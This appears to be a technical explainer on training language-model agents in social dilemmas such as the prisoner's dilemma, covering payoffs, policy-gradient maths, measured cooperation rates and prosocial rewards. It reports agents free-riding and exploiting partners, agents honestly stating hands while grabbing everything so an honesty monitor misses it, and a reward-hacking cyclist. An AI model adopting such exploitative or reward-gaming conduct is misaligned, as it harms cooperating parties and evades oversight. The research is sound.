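# Training language-model agents to cooperate in mixed-motive games

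## Mixed-motive games and how language models are trained to play them

A mixed-motive game is an interaction in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Neighbours who share a well are in such a game, because they all do better if everyone limits their use, but each is tempted to let the others hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has covered these situations since about 1950. They now matter for artificial intelligence because companies use language models (systems trained to continue text) as agents that make decisions for one person or firm and interact with the agents of others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) mentions a small case in which many automated crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites. Their combined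 traffic knocked some of the sites offline, so none of the operators could get the data they wanted from those sites.

### Common and conflicting interests

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games by how much the players' payoffs move together. They range from games of pure common interest, where anything that helps one player helps the rest, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs, to games of pure conflict. The standard two-player case of pure conflict is the zero-sum game, such as chess, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating.

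Games between pure conflict and pure common interest are mixed-motive, and this category is large. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two moves each if we distinguish them only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third. Machine learning nevertheless became known for playing chess, Go and poker. Dafoe and colleagues roughly estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

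A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. Most of the training experiments with language models use social dilemmas, and they use one of these games far more than any other.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose simultaneously. Each can cooperate, which benefits them jointly, or defect, which benefits the defector and harms the other player. The payoffs below come from *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, in which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the game. Each cell gives the row player's points first.

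| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 3 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the other player defects, you earn 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting therefore earns you one point more whatever the other player does. The other player can reason in the same way, so you both defect and get 1 point each, when you could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Papers differ in the exact numbers (Piche and colleagues give 5 points for defecting against a cooperator), but the argument holds as long as the payoffs stay in the same order.

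Repeating the game changes the argument because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made the repeated game famous in the early 1980s, but its record in later tournaments is more mixed.

The threat of retaliation is a stronger deterrent when players value future rounds more. Let a point in the next round be worth γ points now, with γ between 0 and 1. γ can also represent the probability that there will be a next round. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − γ). Always defecting earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). With these payoffs, cooperating earns more than defecting when γ exceeds one third.

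That calculation assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know, they should treat the last round as a single game and defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely play like this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes. They play long games of known length much like open-ended ones until the final few rounds. Language models in training may not play like this either. Piche and colleagues trained theirs on games fixed at ten rounds and found no difference from games that ended at random.

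Repeating a game makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily likely. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, however long the game lasts. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the cooperative equilibria as notoriously hard to reach for learners that each maximise their own reward. Language models trained this way also tend to end up defecting.

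### Four other games

In the public goods game, each player has some money and decides whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. If there are four players and the pot is doubled, a player who puts in 10 gets 5 back, and the other three get 5 each. The giver loses 5, but the group as a whole gains 10. The game is a social dilemma whenever the multiplier is larger than one and smaller than the number of players.

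In the shared-resource game, players cooperate by taking less instead of by giving. The classic example is the pasture open to all herdsmen that Garrett Hardin described in 1968. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while everybody shares the damage to the grass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two differences from the public goods game. The temptation to overgraze grows as others hold back, because a healthy pasture is worth more to whoever overgrazes it. Complete restraint is also not ideal, because an unused pasture feeds no cattle. A high rate of "cooperation" can therefore mean that players are taking less than would be best.

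In the stag hunt, players may fail to cooperate because they doubt each other. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version that Tennant and colleagues use, hunters who pursue the stag together get 4 points each. A hunter who goes after hare while the partner hunts stag gets 3 and the partner gets 0, and two hare hunters get 1 each. The best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, so a hunter who trusts the partner has no reason to defect. But a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 2 points from either choice, and one who thinks the partner is more likely to choose hare expects more points from hunting hare.

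In the trust game, the players move in turn. A sender receives a sum and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The organiser triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who foresees this passes nothing, and neither player gains from the tripling. To cooperate, the sender has to take a risk, while the receiver only has to be fair.

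### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes text in and produces text, so the experimenter has to turn the game into text. The prompt (the text that the model receives) contains the rules, the payoffs and some record of earlier rounds. One round of the prisoner's dilemma, after the pattern that Tennant and colleagues use, looks like this:

> In every round, you and another player, A, pick action1 or action2 at the same time. If both of you pick action1, each gets 3 points. If both pick action2, each gets 1. If only one of you picks action2, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Last round you picked action2 and A picked action1, so you got 4 points and A got 0. Which action will bring you the highest score? Reply with only action1 or action2.

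The prompts deliberately omit the words "prisoner's dilemma", "cooperate" and "defect". A language model has almost certainly seen the game many times in its training text, along with a lot of commentary on how to play it. If it recognises the name, it may repeat that commentary, and the experiment would then measure what the model has read. Tennant and colleagues therefore call the moves action1 and action2, and Piche and colleagues call them A and B. Tennant and colleagues also repeated a training run with the meanings of the two labels swapped and got much the same result, so the labels themselves were not driving it. However, the prompts still show all four payoffs, and a more capable model may well recognise the game from those.

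Tennant and colleagues kept the last line of the prompt, which tells the model to seek the highest score, even when they trained the model on moral rewards. In those runs, the model had to learn to act against the plain wording of its instructions.

A program then reads the action from the model's reply. Tennant and colleagues cut each reply to the length of a label and gave a 6-point penalty for anything other than the two legal answers. They could have blocked illegal answers, but they judged that too restrictive and thought it might let a model hide undesirable behaviour. The penalty did not always work. In about one in six of the early runs, the model never produced a legal move, and they left those runs out of the analysis. The designer also chooses how many earlier rounds the model can see. The prompt above includes one, which is just enough for tit-for-tat, whereas Piche and colleagues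 include all of them.

### How reward changes the weights

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the post-training of language models into three kinds: imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Game training is closest to the third. The program that runs the game computes a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward moves more probable.

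The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a$ after reading text $s$. The *return* is the sum of rewards from the present round onward, with a reward $k$ rounds away multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The factor $\gamma$ is the *discount*, which reduces the weight of later rounds just as γ does in the repeated game. At the discount of 0.9 that Piche and colleagues use for the prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds of mutual cooperation at 3 points each have a return of about 19.5, and ten rounds of mutual defection have a return of about 6.5.

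The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the return that the policy would expect on average from the same position. It measures whether the move was better or worse than usual. *Policy-gradient* methods then change the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

which raises the probability of each action with a positive advantage $A_t$ and lowers that of each action with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

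The two algorithms that matter here differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (*PPO*), which Tennant and colleagues use, commonly trains a second network, the critic, to predict the average return. It also clips the update, so that the model gains nothing from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction away from its old value in one step. The critic is expensive; the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that it is typically as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (*GRPO*), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, keeps the clipping and drops the critic. The model answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction:

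$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The formula shows how a selfish reward affects training in a single round. Suppose the opponent cooperates and the model answers four times, cooperating twice and defecting twice. The rewards are 3, 3, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so cooperation gets an advantage of −1 and defection +1. If the opponent defects, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages are the same. Training therefore makes the model less likely to cooperate, even where cooperation earned 3 points, because defection earns more whatever the opponent does, as in the payoff table.

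Only a comparison of longer stretches of play can show that a defection in round two lost the player points in round three. Sampling several replies at every point of every game would take too much computation, so Piche and colleagues play whole games in groups that share the same random events. To score a move, they take the game's return from that round onward and subtract the average for the other games in the group, so the move gets no credit for earlier rounds. *MARSHAL* (2025), a training system for several cooperative and competitive games, starts from a cruder extension of GRPO that gives the same advantage to every word a player produces in a game, so a wise act of forgiveness and a pointless betrayal in the same game earn equal credit.

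Two further methods limit how much training changes the model. Low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices beside them. Tennant and colleagues trained about 5 per cent as many parameters as the original model has, on a single graphics processor. The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty* subtracts from the objective a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. It is meant to keep the model from losing its other abilities, such as writing coherent sentences. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04, while Piche and colleagues used 0.001 in their two bargaining games and no penalty in the prisoner's dilemma.

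The opponent in training can be a fixed program such as tit-for-tat, a second model that is also learning, or the model itself. In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Because the opponent changes with every update, the agent may become good against its latest version and forget how to handle older ones. To guard against this, Piche and colleagues draw the opponent from a store of past versions in about half of the games. Storing these versions takes little space with LoRA, because they need to save only the small added matrices.

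### Two questions about the result

Suppose training succeeds and the agent cooperates with its own copy in every round. Over ten rounds, each copy collects 30 points. An unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever the other player does, would produce the same record, and so would tit-for-tat. Against an opponent that always defects, the unconditional cooperator collects 0 points and the opponent collects 40. Tit-for-tat loses the first round, defects from then on, and finishes with 9 points to the opponent's 13.

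A high rate of cooperation in training therefore does not show whether the agent is robustly cooperative, meaning that it still cooperates when the labels, the payoffs or the whole game change, and after further training for another purpose. Nor does it show whether an opponent chosen or trained to take advantage of the agent can exploit it. An agent that cooperates unconditionally may keep cooperating through all these changes and still lose to any defector. Always defecting prevents exploitation, but the agent then forgoes 2 points in every round in which it could have cooperated with a willing partner.

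## How cooperative models are before prosocial training, and what self-interested training does

Language models already cooperate to some degree at release, and a prosocial reward has to improve on that baseline. The baseline varies greatly between models and changes with the wording of the prompt.

### Released models in repeated games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games, most of them ten rounds long. The prompt stated the number of rounds, showed the full history and used random letters for the moves. The models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, but the comparison is loose because a ten-round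 game gives players more reason to cooperate.

| Model (developer) | Cooperates overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first two models played something close to tit-for-tat, while the other two defected almost regardless of what the partner did. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the partner had defected (22 per cent of rounds) than after the partner had cooperated (14 per cent), so a partner could gain by defecting against it.

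Models with similar averages can also behave very differently at the end of a game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, when nobody could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87 per cent, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and then always defected in round ten.

A new version of a model also doesn't necessarily play like the old one. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8 to 57 per cent among Google's Flash models. These comparisons are reasonably fair because the small models all faced the same opponents. The nine largest models, however, faced only scripted opponents, and only once per pairing. A reciprocal player's cooperation rate depends on its opponents, so they may account for part of the gap between the small Claude models (about 40 per cent) and the large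 ones (about 70). Affonso attributes the differences between companies mainly to post-training. That is plausible, but comparing the same model before and after post-training would test it more directly.

Cooperation rates also depend on what the moves are called. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, but played an unstable mixture when they were called Circle and Square. Rates measured with the names Cooperate and Defect therefore probably overstate how cooperative a model is.

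The model families that researchers most often train seem to start out cooperative. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma, Qwen, Falcon and Llama models cooperated more than human players in most rounds. The Llama result seems hard to reconcile with Affonso's, which is a reason to measure initial cooperation in every training experiment instead of relying on another paper's measurement.

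### Moral framing, reasoning and instructions

A moral reason to cooperate makes models cooperate more, though by very different amounts. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) built MoralSim, a test in which nine models played the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. In a neutral version, the models cooperated between 0 and 34 per cent of the time. The other versions presented the same games as business stories. In one, two partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, and each could gain by under-reporting. In the others, cooperating meant protecting users' privacy or making a cleaning product less harmful to the environment.

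Every model cooperated more in the stories, but cooperation rates still ranged from 8 to 76 per cent. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20 to 68 per cent, and Qwen3-235B's from 0 to 8 per cent. All the models cooperated less when a low payoff could eliminate them from the game.

A high cooperation rate in MoralSim is not clearly a good result. Half of the opponents always cooperated and half always defected, so tit-for-tat would cooperate a little over 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 76 per cent of the time, so it must have cooperated at least half the time with opponents that always defected.

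The models at the bottom of that list include DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger public goods game, in which seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let its members pay to reward or punish each other. The players then decided how much to put into their group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6.

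Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in the experiment the game was modelled on. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4. It contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, which the four conventional models never did. In one case it explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This left the group as a whole worse off, with o1-mini players earning about 40 tokens a round and GPT-4o players 48.

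These results don't fully support the title *Corrupted by Reasoning*. The reasoning model o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting and rarely did at its low one. Two other reasoning models had high free-riding rates, but each was run only once. Newer evidence also weakens the link between reasoning and defection. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in single-round dilemmas. The newer models nearly always defected, and Gemini did so with its reasoning on or off. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

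But *CoopEval*, unlike the two earlier experiments, prompted each model to maximise its own points, which in a single round means defecting. When Tewolde and colleagues repeated the games, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, the models achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7 per cent in a single round. So the models were often following a selfish instruction competently, and they cooperated when doing so helped them maximise their own points.

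Instructions also affect more recent models. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had models choose between work packages that paid credits to themselves and to another model. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own. GPT-5.6 Sol did this only when the prompt described the partner as its own continuation, as a copy, or as having similar goals. It became more generous when future partners would see its choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 cooperated much less when the prompt said that success was measured by a model's average credits. Perrault and Wilder doubt that current models have firm dispositions here, because framing can change the models' behaviour so much.

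### Cooperation that declines with experience

Cooperation can decline even without training. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, placed teams of five copies of a model in two games for five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents kept written notes from one trial to the next. In the first game, apples grew only if an agent spent time cleaning a river, and in the second, they grew back only if the agents left some uneaten. Each agent saw only its own score.

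In the river world, fewer and fewer agents in almost every team did the cleaning. GPT-6 Sol and several other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In the orchard, every team eventually ate the last apple. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going for much longer than the other models did, but from the third trial on, most of its agents concluded that holding back did not benefit them because other agents would take the apples anyway.

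Each world had only three random set-ups, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Still, these agents became more selfish just from reading their own notes about their scores. Self-interested training applies a similar pressure to the weights.

### Why self-interested training favours defection

Under the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above, if the partner cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $4q + (1-q) = 3q + 1$. Defecting therefore earns 1 more on average, whatever $q$ is.

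Now let the model defect with probability $p$. Its expected payoff in the round is

$$J = 3q + p.$$

Training does not set $p$ directly. It changes the scores, called logits, that the model converts into probabilities. With two moves, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit of defection relative to cooperation. The effect of a small increase in $z$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so each update makes defection more likely. The gradient is largest when the model is equally likely to cooperate or defect ($p = 0.5$) and very small when it almost never defects. A cooperative starting point therefore slows the shift to defection but does not reverse it. A learner that follows this gradient exactly takes about eight times as long to reach even odds from 1 per cent defection as from 10 per cent. If defecting against a cooperator has a payoff of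 5 instead of 4, the advantage of defecting becomes $1 + q$, so the gradient is larger when the partner is more cooperative.

The argument covers one round at a time. In a repeated game, the sign can change if training credits later losses to the defection that caused them. Suppose that defecting now lowers the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by $d$. Since $J$ contains $3q$, the player loses $3d$ points in that round, which are worth $3\gamma d$ now. The net gain from defecting is

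$$1 - 3\gamma d.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating earns more than defecting once $d$, the drop in the partner's probability of cooperating after a defection, exceeds about 0.37. A smaller drop is enough if the partner stays less cooperative for several rounds. By Affonso's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 is about 88 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a defection than after cooperation, and GPT-5 Nano about 1 point. A selfish learner would do better to cooperate with Claude Opus 4.6 and defect against GPT-5 Nano.

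When both players are learning, the partner's reaction can also disappear during training. If the partner starts defecting more often whatever the other player does, it has less cooperation left to withdraw, so $d$ shrinks and defecting again earns the higher reward.

### Three model families trained on their own payoffs

Piche and colleagues tested this on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which played copies of themselves in three games. They used multi-agent GRPO and rewarded each player only with its own payoff. Their method of scoring moves accounts for later retaliation.

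The first game is the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players bid for hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see the values. If the bids add up to more than the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the bids. The third, Trust-and-Split, uses ten coins and hidden values. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message before bidding.

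Bidding more always gets a player a larger share in the current round, so the selfish choice is to bid for everything. In Trust-and-Split, two players who do this get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they told the truth and gave all the coins to whoever valued them more, they would average 50, and over many rounds each would get the coins about equally often.

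All three model families ended up at the greedy level in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above that level and drifted down to it. In the bidding games, Qwen models did better for a while and then fell to the greedy level. Llama and Gemma models began with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so training did not destroy any cooperation that had been earning them points.

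In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to bid the maximum for every item, including items the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them little because the other player also claimed everything. A monitor that checked only whether the messages were honest would not have flagged these agents.

### Short games, self-play and small models

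With a discount of 0.9, ten rounds are enough to make cooperation the better reply to tit-for-tat, and making the game length random did not change the result. Piche and colleagues also trained a selfish learner against a frozen partner that already reciprocated, which they had produced with Advantage Alignment, a method for teaching reciprocity. This learner did come to cooperate. The same kind of selfish training can therefore lead to cooperation when the partner reliably answers defection with defection.

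Self-play is a more serious objection, because a model that plays only against copies of itself may never play against a partner that reacts in this way. Adding past versions of the model as opponents still led to greedy play in all three runs of each game, but past versions are not very different from the present one. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used a much more varied pool of opponents. Their agents played half of their games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits, such as cooperating 80 per cent of the time after a mutual defection. Each agent was rewarded only with its own payoff, and the agents learned to cooperate.

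Weis and colleagues think the varied pool forces an agent to work out during the game whom it is facing and to adjust. Others can influence an agent that adjusts, so each learner gains by pushing the other towards cooperation. When Weis and colleagues removed the varied opponents, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents went back to mutual defection. These games lasted 100 rounds, which is further evidence that short games are not the main cause of defection. The claim that self-interested training leads to defection therefore holds for some sets of partners and not for others. But the agents were small networks trained only on this game, and the experiment did not test whether a language model would respond the same way.

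The objection about model size is the hardest to settle. The Qwen model in most of Piche and colleagues' experiments has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier models of late 2026. The pull of $p(1-p)$ does not depend on size, and a more capable model might find the selfish strategy sooner. But a large model that already reciprocates as sharply as Claude Opus 4.6 would start with a $d$ well above 0.37. Two copies of it might then reward each other for cooperating from the first update, as long as training did not make them less ready to retaliate.

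## What a prosocial reward is, and whose welfare it counts

A designer can keep training from favouring defection by changing the reward without changing the game. Players still collect the same points, but the training program uses those points to compute a different number, which it passes to the learning algorithm as the reward.

### What each reward does to the prisoner's dilemma

Let $x$ be the model's own payoff and $y$ the other player's. The simplest prosocial reward is $x + wy$, where $w$ is the weight on the other player's payoff. With the payoffs used so far, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 3, whichever move the other player makes. Cooperating changes the reward by $3w - 1$, so it is the better move against any opponent when $w$ exceeds 1/3.

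With $w = 1$, the reward is the sum of the payoffs, called the utilitarian reward. Cooperating then earns a reward of 6 rather than 4 against a cooperator, and 4 rather than 2 against a defector. A model that maximises this reward therefore cooperates unconditionally, even against a defector, where it gets 0 points in every round and the defector gets 4.

The table shows the reward that the model receives for each outcome. The symbols α, β and κ belong to two rewards explained below.

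| Reward | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Own plus $w$ times the other's | 3 + 3w | 4w | 4 | 1 + w |
| Sum of payoffs | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | −4α | 4 − 4β | 1 |
| *Homo moralis* | 3 | 3κ | 4 − 3κ | 1 |

Inequity aversion comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed it to explain why people share in some experiments and compete ruthlessly in others. For two players the formula is

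$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x, 0) - \beta \max(x - y, 0).$$

The weight α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. Defecting against a cooperator puts you 4 points ahead, so it is worth 4 − 4β, which is less than the 3 you get from mutual cooperation once β exceeds 1/4. Cooperating with a defector puts you 4 points behind and is worth −4α, while mutual defection is worth 1, so defecting is always the better reply to a defector. When β exceeds 1/4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

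Trust then decides the outcome. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability $p$ should cooperate when

$$p > \frac{1 + 4\alpha}{4(\alpha + \beta)}.$$

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no larger than α, since people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Under those limits, the right-hand side is always above 5/8, so two inequity-averse players who start out unsure of each other will tend to defect.

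Tennant and colleagues base the deontological reward on conduct, subtracting a fixed penalty when the model defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round. With a penalty of 3, defecting against a player who has just cooperated is worth 1 instead of 4 if that player cooperates again, and −2 instead of 1 if that player defects, so cooperating is better by 2 points either way. If the other player has just defected, no penalty applies and defecting is better by 1 point. The best move in each round is therefore to copy the other player's last move.

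This is close to tit-for-tat, with two differences. The rule does not specify the first move, because there is nothing yet to copy, and a learner that looks further ahead may forgive a defection. If the learner retaliates against a tit-for-tat opponent, the two take turns defecting and the learner gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Cooperating instead gets it 3 every round, which is worth more when the discount factor exceeds 1/3.

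Tennant and colleagues also use the penalty without the game's payoffs. After the opponent defects, both moves earn zero. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both avoid every penalty, so they earn the same reward. What the model does after a defection therefore depends on how it behaved before training.

The last row of the table is *homo moralis*, a type of player that Alger and Weibull (2012) derived from a model of how preferences evolve. This player gives weight 1 − κ to the actual payoff and weight κ to the payoff that would result if the other player made the same move. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ. Cooperating is better in both columns when κ exceeds 1/3.

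### How the thresholds depend on the game

Altruism and *homo moralis* have the same threshold only because of these payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator yields 5 instead of 4, as in the version that Piche and colleagues use, the moralist needs a κ above 1/2 to cooperate with a cooperator. The altruist needs a $w$ above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only above 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. Setting $w = 1/2$ would therefore reward a model for defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors, which is the reverse of reciprocity.

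Giving only partial weight to the other player's welfare can also weaken cooperation in repeated play. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) finds that both altruism and morality can reduce the prospects of cooperation in an infinitely repeated game. Altruism can do this because an altruist may be unable to make a credible threat. With the payoff of 5 and a $w$ between 1/4 and 2/3, the altruist is still tempted to defect against a cooperator, but would rather cooperate with a defector than punish one. Its threat to defect forever is therefore not credible, although two selfish players could have used the same threat to sustain cooperation.

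Rewarding an agent with the sum of both players' payoffs favours cooperation, whether the opponent cooperates or defects, only if the total after a one-sided defection lies between the totals for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The standard payoffs meet this condition, with totals of 2 for mutual defection, 4 for one-sided defection and 6 for mutual cooperation, but the definition of a prisoner's dilemma does not guarantee it.

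Alger and Weibull also find that morality can remove bad equilibria from coordination games, while altruism cannot. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both go left, 1 each if both go right, and nothing if they miss each other. When both are going right, an altruist who switches to left loses a point and makes the partner lose one too, so no amount of altruism helps. A moralist with κ above 1/2 switches. Altruism can help in the stag hunt, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone leaves the partner with 3 points instead of 1. There, a weight $w$ above 1/2 makes hunting the stag the better choice whatever the partner does.

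With more than two players, the designer must decide whether to add up the others' payoffs or average them. In the public goods game with four players and a doubled pot, giving 10 costs the giver 5 and brings the other three 5 each. If the reward adds the others' payoffs, giving increases the agent's reward once $w$ exceeds 1/3. If it averages them, $w$ must exceed 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that adding has a drawback in large groups, because the others' payoffs may far outweigh the agent's own.

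Inequity aversion is more fragile in groups. Fehr and Schmidt show that, under some conditions, one selfish player can lead everyone to stop contributing. The four-player game meets those conditions. If one player keeps 10 and three give 10, the free rider ends with 25 and the givers with 15. A giver who stops gets 20, the same as the free rider and more than the two remaining givers. Continuing to give is better only if 2β − α exceeds 1.5, which is impossible when β is below 1 and no larger than α.

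### Reward shaping in the strict sense

Researchers often call all of this reward shaping, but in its narrower sense the term means adding rewards that help a learner find the best behaviour faster without changing the goal. A carelessly designed bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. For example, a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for progress towards its destination learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

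Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. The safe form starts from a potential Φ, a number that the designer attaches to every state. On each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner receives an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose a designer tries to encourage cooperation this way, with Φ = 2 after a round of mutual cooperation, Φ = 0 otherwise, and a discount factor of 0.9. The bonus is 1.8 for entering mutual cooperation, −0.2 for each round of staying, and −2 for leaving. A player who enters and then leaves in the next round gets a total bonus of 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. A player who stays forever also gets zero, because the later losses of 0.2 a round add up to 1.8 after discounting. Every path has a total bonus of zero, so if defection was optimal before, it still is.

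*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves in a second theorem that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee in general, apart from rescaling the original reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the potential has the same effect as giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is, which experience can then correct.

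Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the guarantee covers a single agent. When several agents learn together in a game with more than one equilibrium, shaping can affect which one they reach, and researchers have used potentials to do this. Strict shaping might therefore be enough to reach the better equilibrium in a stag hunt. A single-round prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium, so the designer has to change the goal, as every reward in the table except the first does.

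### From small networks to language models

Most of these rewards were first tried on small neural networks trained only on the game. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in stag hunts, making either player more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting the stag. In the stag hunt described earlier, a selfish player hunts the stag only if it thinks its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. With $w = 1/4$, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

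In the simplest two-player stag hunt, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In two-player grid games, a single prosocial agent helped in a game about waiting for plants to ripen but did little in a version of the stag hunt. With five players, a prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could lead the others to cooperate, but one had little influence when all five played each other. In a game where everyone's result depended on whoever worked least, making all five prosocial still did not produce good coordination. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warned that in a social dilemma, unlike in a stag hunt, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

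In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied social dilemmas with groups of five. Their two games, Cleanup and Harvest, resemble the river and orchard worlds of *OpenSocialJax*. Because players eat apples at different times, each agent compared running totals of reward, in which older rewards counted less, instead of single payoffs.

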